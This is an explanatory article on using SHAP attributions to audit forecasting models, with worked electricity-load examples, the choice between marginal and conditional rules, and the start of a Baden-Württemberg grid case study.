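# SHAP explanations for auditing forecasting models: what they show domain experts and where they mislead

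## How a SHAP explanation of a forecast is made and read

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine-learning model's prediction by splitting it into a sum of contributions, one for each input. It calculates them using the Shapley value, a rule from a 1953 game theory paper for dividing the payoff of a joint effort among the participants. Researchers began applying the rule to predictive models around 2010, but it became popular only after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named the method and showed that several existing explanation techniques were approximations of it. Free software followed, and analysts now use SHAP on models in medicine, finance and energy.

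Much of the appeal of SHAP is the hope that a doctor or a grid engineer who can see why a model predicted what it did will notice when the prediction is wrong, even without knowing how the model works inside. An audit is an expert's check of whether to trust a forecasting model or one of its forecasts. How much SHAP can help with an audit depends first on what SHAP values mean.

### A forecast and its features

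A forecasting model predicts future values of a quantity from past values and other inputs. Suppose a grid operator wants to forecast tomorrow's electricity load, the total power its customers will draw. The inputs, or features, might be the load in each of the last 24 hours, the temperature expected tomorrow, and a flag that equals 1 on public holidays and 0 on other days. Statisticians call such a model multivariate because it combines several series. A past value used as a feature is called a lag. Its number is how many steps it lies before the first hour of the forecast, so lag 1 is the latest measured hour and lag 24 is the hour exactly one day before the forecast starts. The horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches.

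A few input variables can quickly produce many features. *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a worked example in the documentation of the open-source forecasting library Darts, uses hourly electricity consumption of households and small businesses in Zurich. Its model takes 24 lags of consumption, plus the hour of the day and the day of the week for each of the next 24 hours. It predicts consumption in each of those 24 hours from these 72 features.

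Each of those 24 values needs its own explanation. For the twelfth hour of the forecast, the model relies heavily on lag 13, which is exactly one day earlier, because consumption repeats from day to day. For the fourteenth hour, a different lag is influential. A single ranking of features for the whole day would hide these differences, so the software produces a separate row of 72 attributions for each hour, or 1,728 for one day's forecast. Each attribution is the amount of a prediction credited to one feature.

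### How SHAP divides the credit

An example with two features shows the arithmetic. Suppose tomorrow will be cold and a public holiday, and the model predicts a load of 48 gigawatts (GW). With neither fact known, the prediction is 50 GW. This is the base value from which all attributions start, and it is the model's average prediction over a sample of past inputs. With only the cold known, the prediction is 56 GW because people heat their homes. With only the holiday known, it is 46 GW because offices and factories close.

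The two facts together lower the prediction by 2 GW, and the question is how much of that belongs to each. The answer changes with the order in which one reveals them:

| Order | Credit to cold | Credit to holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Cold first, then holiday | 56 − 50 = +6 | 48 − 56 = −8 |
| Holiday first, then cold | 48 − 46 = +2 | 46 − 50 = −4 |
| Average | +4 | −6 |

There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both. Cold receives +4 GW and the holiday receives −6 GW, which takes the forecast from the baseline of 50 GW to 48 GW. An attribution computed this way is called a SHAP value.

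Neither number matches what the feature does alone. Cold by itself adds 6 GW and a holiday by itself removes 4, so the forecast would be 52 GW if the effects simply added up. The model predicts 4 GW less than that, perhaps because cold weather matters less when workplaces are empty. This difference comes from the combination of the two features, and the Shapley value assigns half of it to each. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes an extension called SHAP interaction values, which reports the interaction separately, whereas an ordinary SHAP value combines it with the feature's own effect in one number. In this example, the extension would list +6 GW for cold, −4 GW for the holiday, and −2 GW to each feature for the interaction.

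For *n* features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset that leaves out feature *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, both fractions are one half, so the formula gives the average in the table.

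The case for this formula over any other way of splitting credit is that it alone satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, state them as follows:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the base value.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute the same to every subset receive the same attribution.
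- Dummy player: a feature that never changes anything receives zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, so are its attributions.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list, in which the important property is consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes the same or more, whatever the other features are, that feature's attribution must not fall. Older measures of feature importance fail this test. Lundberg and colleagues built two small decision trees that predict a disease risk from fever and cough, and gave cough a larger effect in the second tree. Three commonly used measures assigned cough less importance there.

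Biccari and colleagues proved that the only rule satisfying all four axioms for a model with several outputs is the ordinary Shapley value applied to each output separately. A rule that mixed credit across the 24 hourly rows would therefore violate at least one axiom. By additivity, the attributions for the day's total load are the sums of the hourly ones, but a feature that raises the morning forecast and lowers the evening one by the same amount will show a total of zero.

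*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), the paper for a software package of that name, gives the example of a simple model that predicts daily temperature from the two previous days. The base value is the average of the series, 15.3 degrees. For the first day ahead, the most recent day's attribution is −5.98 and the previous day's is −4.67, which gives a forecast of 4.65 degrees. For the third day ahead, the attributions shrink to −5.28 and −4.10, and the forecast rises to 5.92 degrees. The recent cold days lower the forecast at every step, but by a little less each day as the model moves back towards the average.

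### Filling in the features that are absent

Most models cannot make the prediction "with only the cold known" that the example assumed, because they need a value for every input, including the holiday flag. Computing *v*(*S*) therefore requires a rule for filling in the missing inputs, which the axioms do not supply. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that every variant of SHAP satisfies the axioms for its own version of *v*, so the axioms cannot be used to choose between the variants.

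*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes three such rules. The simplest replaces each absent feature with a fixed value, such as zero or the average. But zero is often arbitrary. Chen and colleagues show a model in which being male receives an attribution of 0 or −10, depending only on whether the programmer coded men as 0 or 1. Zero would be just as arbitrary for temperature, since 0°C and 0°F are different temperatures.

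The other two rules therefore average over many plausible values, which come from a sample of past inputs called the background data. They differ in how they use it:

- **Marginal SHAP** fills in absent features without regard to the features that are present. To find the prediction with only the cold known, the software keeps tomorrow's temperature, copies the remaining features from a randomly chosen past day, whatever the weather was on that day, and runs the model. It repeats this for many past days and averages the results.
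- **Conditional SHAP** fills in absent features with values that are likely given the features that are present. With tomorrow's low temperature fixed, the remaining features would come from days about as cold as tomorrow.

The two give different answers when features are correlated, as lags and weather usually are. Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute, because past data seldom contain enough matching cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of trying to find people who are exactly 5.879 feet tall. When several features must match, the only matching case may be the one being explained, so the analyst has to fit another statistical model to estimate the likely values.

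A user may not realise which of the two kinds of SHAP value they are seeing. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but then assumed independent features to make the computation feasible, which amounts to using the marginal rule. Jullum and colleagues report that almost all current packages compute only marginal SHAP. For tree models, the most popular package, the SHAP library for Python, applies the marginal rule by default if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it estimates the averages from the number of training examples that passed down each branch of the trees. This method is meant to approximate conditional SHAP but, according to Jullum and colleagues, is often very inaccurate.

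The background data also determine what the forecast is compared with. A January day is cold compared with a whole year of data, so temperature receives a large attribution. If the background contains only other January days, the same day may be ordinary, in which case the base value is higher and the attribution is close to zero. Both explanations are correct for their own background. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background rows for tree models. In the Zurich example, the background is a single week in late August, so every attribution is relative to late-summer consumption.

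### Computing SHAP values at a reasonable cost

The formula runs over every subset of the features. Each feature is either in or out, so *n* features make 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets. Cold and holiday make four, and ten features make about a thousand. The 72 features of the Zurich model make close to 5 followed by 21 zeros, and each subset requires one run of the model for every row of background data, so nobody computes the formula directly.

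One option is to estimate the SHAP values by permutation sampling, which picks a random order of the features, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. For the Zurich model, a single order takes 73 evaluations of *v*. Each feature's average change approaches its SHAP value as more orders are sampled, though the result varies somewhat between runs.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the attributions by regression. The software evaluates a sample of feature subsets and finds the attributions that best reproduce the resulting predictions, approximating each prediction as the base value plus the attributions of the features present. It gives most weight to subsets that contain very few features or nearly all of them, and it requires an exact match for the empty and the full set. In the load example, the fit must therefore give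 50 GW for the empty set and 48 GW for the full set. Attributions of +4 and −6 give 54 GW for cold alone and 44 GW for the holiday alone. Both are 2 GW below the true values of 56 and 46, and no other pair that meets the requirement fits better. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes all subsets and an estimate if it uses a sample. The sampling method strongly affects how many evaluations an accurate estimate needs. Jullum and colleagues cite experiments in which better weighting and pairing of subsets reached the usual accuracy with between 5% and 50% of the evaluations.

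Both of these methods work for any model. TreeSHAP works only for decision trees, but it doesn't need to sample subsets. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features that ends in a number, and many strong forecasting models add up the outputs of hundreds of such trees. A path through a tree of depth 10 tests at most ten features, so the others don't affect where it ends. TreeSHAP can therefore track the proportion of all subsets that would go down each branch instead of following each subset separately. For a model with 100 features and trees of depth 10, this reduces a factor of 2<sup>100</sup> in the running time to 10². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. The result is exact, but only for the chosen rule for absent features.

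Some cases need even less computation. In a linear model under the marginal rule, the SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, so the analyst can work it out by hand. The analyst can also treat a group of features as one, as the software of Jullum and colleagues does by default with the lags of each variable. The Zurich model would then have three groups and only eight subsets, but the explanation would no longer show which past hour mattered.

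### Reading the plots

Most people read SHAP values from plots rather than tables. The SHAP library can draw several kinds, and three of them make up most of what an auditor is likely to see.

A waterfall plot shows a local explanation, meaning an explanation of one forecast. It starts at the base value, adds one bar per feature, red if the feature raises the prediction and blue if it lowers it, and ends at the forecast. In the load example, it would start at 50 GW, rise by 4 for the cold, fall by 6 for the holiday and end at 48. A force plot shows the same information in a single horizontal strip.

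A summary plot gives a global explanation, covering many forecasts together. Each feature has its own line, and the features with the largest average SHAP values, ignoring sign, are at the top. Each dot on a line is one forecast. Its horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's value, usually blue for low and red for high. In the Zurich example, red dots lie to the right for recent lags, meaning that high recent consumption raises the forecast. A simpler version replaces the dots with one bar per feature, which hides how the feature's effect varies between forecasts. Lundberg and colleagues trained a mortality model on the health records of 9,932 people and found that blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority with high readings. The dots show this as a long tail to the right, but a bar showing the average would make blood pressure look moderately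 important. A holiday flag in a load model would probably look similar, since it matters on only a handful of days a year.

A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Each dot is one prediction. A straight line means the prediction rises or falls in proportion to the feature, and a bend can mark a threshold. If dots at the same horizontal position spread out vertically, the feature's effect depends on another feature. In the mortality model, colouring the dots by age showed that the same high blood pressure added more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older ones.

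Readers of a forecast explanation also need to check the horizon, because each of these plots normally shows a single step. The ranking for 12 hours ahead can differ from the ranking for 24 hours ahead, as it does in the Zurich example. Darts also draws a heatmap with forecast steps on one axis and features on the other. In it, many of the lags most strongly influence the forecast hour exactly one day after them.

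### Early tests with people

Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, tested it on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The tests measured something fairly narrow, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that the explanations suit human users. In one, 30 people were told about a sickness score that is 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and were asked to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. In the other, 52 people read a story about three men who earn money according to the best score among them. The men scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned 5 dollars, which the participants had to divide among them. The Shapley value gives 3 dollars to the first man, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. In both tests, the most common human answer agreed with SHAP much better than with the rival methods.

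The 2018 tree study repeated the idea with 34 participants who were not selected for knowledge of machine learning. They saw a small decision tree for disease risk and learned that a person with both fever and cough had a risk of 80, up from an average of 20. When asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, most split them equally, as SHAP does. A smaller group gave more to fever, and a still smaller one gave more to cough. *Explainable AI for Trees*, a follow-up preprint by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), extended the comparison to 12 scenarios with simple models and found agreement with SHAP in all of them.

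This is reasonable evidence that people find the division of credit natural, but not that they can find mistakes. The participants had a complete description of a tiny model, and nobody asked them whether its output was right. An expert in an audit, by contrast, has a model too large to describe and a prediction that may be wrong.

### What an auditor wants to know

An expert who opens a SHAP plot of a load forecast usually has one of four questions in mind:

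- Does the model lean on sensible inputs? An engineer would expect temperature and yesterday's load near the top, and would want to know why if the day of the month were there.
- Does it use a broken or leaked input? A temperature sensor may be stuck at one value. A leaked input contains information that will not exist at the time of the forecast, for example tomorrow's measured temperature where only a weather forecast is available.
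- Will it fail in new conditions, such as a colder winter than any in the training data?
- Is this forecast wrong?

SHAP values bear most directly on the first question, because they describe the model's output. They do not measure its accuracy, since the formula contains only predictions and not the load that customers actually draw. If tomorrow's load turns out to be 60 GW instead of 48, the attributions are still +4 and −6, and they still add up. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists poor generalisation, meaning bad performance on data the model was not trained on, among the things that lead interpreters to wrong conclusions.

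Applying the same formula to the model's error instead of its prediction shows how each feature affects accuracy. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted the length of hospital procedures from 2,185 features. They trained it on one year of records, simulated its use over the next three, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the error attributed to the room 6 feature changed clearly at that point. The method also exposed a temporary fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had known about. These results are encouraging for detecting broken inputs, but the researchers knew where to look for the swap, and with 2,185 features somebody has to decide which plots to inspect. The method also needs the true outcomes, so it can reveal a fault after the event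 but not whether tomorrow's forecast is wrong.

SHAP values describe the model's behavior, not the world outside the model. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues illustrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP library's documentation that simulates customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. The model predicts more renewals from customers who report more bugs, and the SHAP values correctly show this pattern. But in the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often. Similarly, the +4 GW for cold weather means that the temperature input raised the model's prediction by that amount. It doesn't establish that a colder day would raise the actual load by 4 GW, which depends on customers and their heating.

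## A two-input forecaster whose workings are known: what correlation does to attributions

With only two correlated inputs, we can work out marginal and conditional SHAP values by hand and compare them with what the model does.

Suppose a model predicts the next hour's load from the last two hourly readings. It copies the latest reading, *x*₂, and ignores the earlier one, *x*₁. Both readings are standardised, so 0 is the average load and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Their correlation is 0.9. Suppose *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, so load was very high and has started to fall. The model predicts 1. Its average prediction is 0, so the attributions must add up to 1.

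### Three ways to split the same forecast

The Shapley formula needs the expected prediction for each set of known inputs. This is 0 when neither input is known. It is 1 when *x*₂ is known, whether or not *x*₁ is also known, because the model uses only *x*₂. The two kinds of SHAP differ only in the expected prediction when *x*₁ alone is known.

Marginal SHAP fills in *x*₂ from randomly chosen past hours, whatever the value of *x*₁. Those hours average 0, so knowing *x*₁ changes nothing. In either order, the earlier reading adds 0 and the latest reading adds 1, so the attributions for (*x*₁, *x*₂) are (0, 1).

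Conditional SHAP fills in *x*₂ with values that are likely after a reading of 2. If the inputs are normally distributed, the average of those values is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The order now matters:

| Order | Credit to *x*₁ | Credit to *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ first, then *x*₂ | 1.8 − 0 = +1.8 | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 |
| *x*₂ first, then *x*₁ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Average | +0.9 | +0.1 |

Conditional SHAP therefore gives (0.9, 0.1). The input that the model ignores receives nine times as much credit as the one it copies.

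A third answer comes from only the first row of the table. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom, keeps the other three, and lets the analyst decide how much weight each order gets. For a time series, it counts only the order in which the readings arrived, which gives (1.8, −0.8).

All three answers are arithmetically correct, but they answer different questions:

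- **(0, 1)** describes how the forecast responds to each input separately. If somebody changed *x*₁ and left *x*₂ alone, nothing would happen. An engineer who wants to know whether a fault in the earlier reading can affect the forecast needs this answer.
- **(0.9, 0.1)** describes how much each reading reveals about the forecast, averaged over learning it first or second. A person who knew only *x*₁ could already make a good guess at what the model would predict.
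- **(1.8, −0.8)** describes how the expected forecast changed as the readings came in. After the first it stood at 1.8, and the second was lower than expected and brought it down to 1.

The −0.8 is easy to misread. The latest reading is above average, and the model raises its forecast when that reading rises. The attribution is negative only because a reading of 2 is usually followed by a reading above 1.

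*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that the ordinary and time-ordered versions coincide under the marginal rule. That is true here because *x*₂ adds 1 whether it comes first or second. But if two features interact, as cold weather and the holiday did in the earlier load example, the order changes the credit under the marginal rule too.

Frye and colleagues tried time ordering on a neural network that classifies one-second recordings of brain activity as seizure or no seizure. They divided the model's accuracy, rather than a single prediction, among the 178 time steps in each recording. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second. The time-ordered values fell by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25 steps, meaning that later steps added little to what the model could already learn from the earlier ones. The researchers also trained a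 separate classifier on the first *t* steps for every *t*, and the accuracy of these classifiers closely followed the running total of the time-ordered values. The contrast with ordinary Shapley values is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the rule as well as the ordering, using the marginal rule for the ordinary values and the conditional rule for the time-ordered ones.

Time determines the causal order of lags, but the analyst has to specify the order for other pairs of features. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal order would cancel the benefit of the method, and they advise having a domain expert check it first.

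### How neighbouring lags share the credit

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines how conditional SHAP divides credit in a model that adds three features with weights 1, 2 and 3. In its example, each feature equals 1 and has a mean of 0. If the features are independent, their attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If the last two have a correlation of 0.99, the formula gives them 2.495 and 2.505, so the explanation barely shows that their weights are 2 and 3.

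The same thing happens with many lags. If ten neighbouring lags are nearly identical, each receives about a tenth of their combined credit, even if the model uses only one of them. On a summary plot, all ten could rank below a feature that matters much less than the ten combined.

Marginal SHAP avoids this by following the model's weights, but those weights may be partly accidental. A model that copies the latest reading and one that averages two nearly identical readings will make almost the same forecasts. Marginal SHAP gives the earlier reading no credit in the first model and half the credit in the second. Neither result is good evidence about which past hour matters for electricity demand.

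Correlation also makes one feature's attribution depend on the values of others. Biccari and colleagues derive an exact formula for conditional SHAP in linear models with normally distributed inputs, in which every attribution can depend on how far each input is from its mean. If *x*₁ had been 3 instead of 2, the forecast would still be 1, but the attributions would change from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.35, −0.35). An auditor comparing the two days might think the model had started to treat the latest reading differently.

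One way to avoid the problem is to explain the two lags as a single group. All three methods give the pair a total of 1, so the group's attribution does not depend on how they divide the credit between the lags. However, the choice of method still matters when several groups are correlated with each other, as temperature and past load are.

### Two inputs that always agree

A second example shows a more serious problem with marginal SHAP. Suppose *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ in the data, as it would if two meters measured the same load. Adding the term 5(*x*₂ − *x*₁) to the model changes no forecast on real data, because the term is zero for every real record. Accuracy tests on such data therefore cannot distinguish the new model from the old one.

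At *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 2, both models predict 2. The new one can also be written as 6*x*₂ − 5*x*₁. With means of zero, each marginal SHAP value in a linear model is simply the weight times the input:

| Model | Credit to *x*₁ | Credit to *x*₂ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| *x*₂ + 5(*x*₂ − *x*₁) | −10 | +12 | 2 |

The 5 is arbitrary. With 50 in its place, the attributions would be −100 and +102, and the forecast would still be 2.

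When both meters measure load correctly, a rise of 1 in load raises both readings and the forecast by 1. An expert who saw −10 and +12 in a waterfall plot would probably conclude, wrongly, that a high reading on the first meter is a strong reason to expect low load. They might also mistake the forecast for the small remainder of two large opposing effects, and worry about its accuracy.

But the attributions do show how the model would respond to a broken meter. If the second meter fails and reports 0 while the first still reads 2, the new model predicts −10. If the first meter fails instead, it predicts 12. These predictions equal the two attributions because marginal SHAP runs the model with one real reading and an unrelated value for the other. The original model would have predicted 0 and 2, respectively. An auditor concerned about sensor faults would want to know about this difference,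 even though it has never affected a forecast.

Conditional SHAP does not reveal it. Either reading alone determines the forecast of 2, so each input receives +1 in both models. Biccari and colleagues prove more generally that the conditional SHAP values of two models differ by at most twice the largest difference between their predictions on the data. Two models with identical predictions on the data therefore have identical explanations.

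Inputs rarely agree exactly outside duplicated columns and backup sensors, but they often agree closely. With a correlation of 0.999, the extra term would typically change the forecast by about 0.22 standard deviations, which could be mistaken for ordinary forecast error. The marginal attributions at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 2 would still be −10 and +12.

The same gap between the inputs that really occur and those that SHAP fills in also lets a model's owner influence what SHAP shows.

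### A general claim about time series, and its own test

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a paper from July 2026, builds a case against SHAP on very similar examples. It uses three models, in which β, γ and δ are constants other than zero:

- Model 1 uses only the latest reading: β*x*₂.
- Model 2 uses both readings: β*x*₂ + γ*x*₁.
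- Model 3 is Model 1 plus a term that is always zero on the data: β*x*₂ + γ(*x*₂ − δ*x*₁).

For the first two models, *x*₂ equals δ*x*₁ plus random noise. For the third, it equals δ*x*₁ exactly.

The paper proposes two conditions for a faithful explanation. On-manifold evaluation requires that attributions depend only on how the model behaves on inputs that can occur, so two models that agree on all such inputs must receive the same attributions. Conditional separation requires that an input receive zero if it adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. Under these conditions, the earlier reading should receive zero in Models 1 and 3 and a positive score in Model 2.

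The paper tests four methods that rely on changing the inputs. KernelSHAP is the general-purpose method described earlier. TimeSHAP adapts it to models that read sequences, and ShapTime is another Shapley-based method for forecasts. TS-MULE alters segments of the series and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. These are their scores for *x*₁:

| Method | Model 1 (should be 0) | Model 2 (should be above 0) | Model 3 (should be 0) |
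|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

No method is right on all three models. The paper goes further and claims that such methods cannot distinguish a direct influence from one that passes through a later reading. One of its theorems concludes that SHAP credits the earlier reading in a case like Model 1, whether it uses the marginal or the conditional rule. The table contradicts this, because KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP both separate the two cases correctly, scoring 0.00 in Model 1 and well above zero in Model 2.

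The paper's theorem is correct only for conditional SHAP, because the proof relies on the expected forecast given *x*₁ alone. In the first worked example that value was 1.8, which conditional SHAP uses and marginal SHAP does not. Marginal SHAP gives zero to any input the model ignores, however strongly it is correlated with the others.

ShapTime clearly fails in Model 1, with a score of 1.27. The case against TS-MULE in Model 1 is weaker, since its score there is only 0.01, compared with 0.40 in Model 2. The paper even counts the same score of 0.01 as a success when another method, Dynamask, gives it to the real influence in Model 2.

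In Model 3, the remaining case, all four methods credit *x*₁. This is the two-meter problem again. Whether it is an error depends on whether one accepts the first condition, and someone auditing a model for sensor faults has a good reason not to accept it.

The second condition also causes a problem in Model 3, where each reading determines the other. The latest reading adds no information once the earlier one is known, so by the paper's rule it should also receive zero. Neither input would then get any credit for a forecast that varies with them, and no method whose attributions add up to the forecast could satisfy the condition.

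According to the paper, methods that replace absent values with realistic ones are more promising. Two of these, FIT and WinIT, correctly score 0.00 in Models 1 and 3, but they also score 0.00 in Model 2, where they miss a real influence. The paper leaves open how to construct a method that meets both conditions.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe the choice between the two rules as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it follows what the program does with each input. Conditional SHAP is true to the data because it accounts for which inputs occur together.

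The first argument for marginal SHAP is that it gives no credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using records of 25,535 people. They left out body mass index. When they included it among the features to explain anyway, marginal SHAP gave it zero, while conditional SHAP gave it some credit and gave the other features less. If body mass index had come from a faulty scale, the conditional explanation would have pointed an auditor to an input that the model never receives.

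Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a more theoretical argument for the same side. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, they distinguish between observing that a feature has a certain value and setting it to that value. Observing a high *x*₁ makes a high *x*₂ more likely, but typing a high *x*₁ into the program does not change *x*₂. They argue that dropping a feature from a model's input is an operation on the program, so the values substituted for dropped features should not depend on the values of the features that remain. Their argument concerns cause and effect within the program, not in the electricity system.

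Chen, Janizek and colleagues also tested the two rules on loan applications. They trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. Then they replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much more with the marginal ranking. That result is close to guaranteed for a model of this type, because marginal SHAP measures almost exactly what happens when one input moves to its average. The test shows that marginal SHAP is the right tool for answering this question, but it doesn't show that applicants usually want to know this or could change one feature without changing others.

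The case for conditional SHAP is that marginal SHAP can create unrealistic inputs. In Frye and colleagues' census example, the marginal rule can combine "never married" with "husband". Implausible combinations of lags are less obvious but just as easy to produce. In the first example, after a reading of 2, about 95% of real next readings lie between 0.95 and 2.65. If marginal SHAP draws the next reading from all past hours, about five out of six draws fall outside that range. Jullum and colleagues argue that a model's output for combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance. Such inputs do no harm in a model that copies one number, but a large neural network may output almost anything for them, and marginal SHAP averages those outputs into the explanation.

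Conditional SHAP is also better when the model is only a means of studying something else. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to use one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because a gene that the model left out could still receive credit through correlated genes that it used. A load analyst looking for useful weather stations might prefer conditional SHAP for the same reason. Conditional SHAP can also show that a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers removed, although a simple correlation analysis may show this too.

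The main practical objection to conditional SHAP is that it needs a second model, either to estimate the likely values or to predict the first model's output directly from subsets of the features. Errors in this second model become errors in the explanation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shapr and xplainfi, two packages that can estimate conditional importances, do not provide confidence intervals with established coverage. Without such intervals, a user cannot easily tell whether a small attribution is real.

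Conditional SHAP can also be slow to calculate. In the gene experiment, the estimation it requires took six hours on a laptop, even with the simplifying assumption that the inputs were normally distributed. Switching from Lasso to Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated features, took seconds and allowed marginal SHAP to recover the true genes about as well. This may be the better solution for an analyst who can choose the model, but it does not help an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

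*RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that fills in absent features as marginal SHAP does but excludes combinations that a classifier labels unrealistic. This removes the worst inputs, but the result depends on how good the classifier is.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that neither rule is right in general and that being true to the model is best for most explanations, where the model is the subject. This seems a reasonable starting point for an audit, especially if the concern is a broken input. When features are strongly correlated, it makes sense to compute both sets of attributions and investigate if they differ greatly. In the two-meter example, the difference between (−10, +12) and (+1, +1) would show that the model behaves very differently once the meters disagree.

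There is little evidence so far that the choice of Shapley version helps people make better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews and found that none improved accuracy, although the conditional version made participants more confident.

### What authors should disclose

A reader can interpret an attribution only if its author states how they computed it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls a Shapley value underdetermined when it is reported without its rule for absent features. In the first example, the Shapley value of the earlier reading is 0 or 0.9 depending on that rule, and in the time-ordered version it is 1.8.

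They propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. The first three define what the study explains:

1. the model, its training data and the exact output;
2. what counts as a feature, including any grouping, and how the plots transform the values;
3. the background data or other reference point.

The next four concern the method:

4. the rule for absent features;
5. how the software chooses or samples subsets of features;
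6. which axioms the method satisfies;
7. the approximation error, with the number of samples and the random seeds.

The last three cover the evidence that the explanation is sound:

8. a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when one randomises the model's internal weights;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches what the model computes, and one of stability, meaning how little it changes under small disturbances;
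10. the known problems that apply, such as correlated features.

An illustrative entry for a credit-risk model is a short paragraph that specifies the 14 input columns, 1,000 background rows, the marginal rule and the exact TreeSHAP method. It includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For tabular data, they recommend using marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when the correlation is structural, for instance when one column is a function of another.

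Lags of one series fit that description well. A forecasting study following the checklist would also need to give the horizon under the first item and say under the second whether it explains each lag separately. The fourth item matters most for the examples in this section, because readers need it to know whether a score of zero means that the model ignores a lag or that the lag carries no information about the forecast.

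## Electricity load in south-west Germany: one task, several different explanations

TransnetBW runs the high-voltage grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, where demand typically peaks at about 14 GW. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2026), Hertel, Pütz and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) used the grid's load to test a forecasting model designed to be explained with SHAP. They compared the model's explanations with those of established methods and found that they differed on which inputs matter most.

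The models forecast the load for each hour of the next week (168 hours). Their inputs are the hourly load over the previous week and six hourly series that cover both weeks: the hour, the day of the week, the month, a holiday flag, temperature and precipitation. That makes 2,184 features. The researchers trained the models on data from 2015 to 2018, chose settings on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half.

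The weather data are a reconstruction of the weather that actually occurred, so the models receive next week's actual temperature, whereas an operator would have only a forecast. This leak makes the errors look smaller than they would be in operation. Researchers often accept it when they have no archive of past weather forecasts, as Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, a follow-up on the same grid. A SHAP plot would not reveal the problem, because temperature is a sensible input whether it is observed or forecast.

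### How SHAPformer leaves inputs out

SHAPformer, the model that Hertel and colleagues built, can make a forecast from any subset of its inputs, so it needs no rule for filling in absent features. It is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. An explanation takes four steps:

1. **Group the features.** The past load forms seven groups, one per day. Each of the other six series forms one group. Thirteen groups have 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 subsets.
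2. **Mask the absent groups.** A Transformer combines pieces of information through a mechanism called attention, which gives each piece a weight. To drop a group, the software sets its weights to zero.
3. **Run the model** on all 8,192 subsets.
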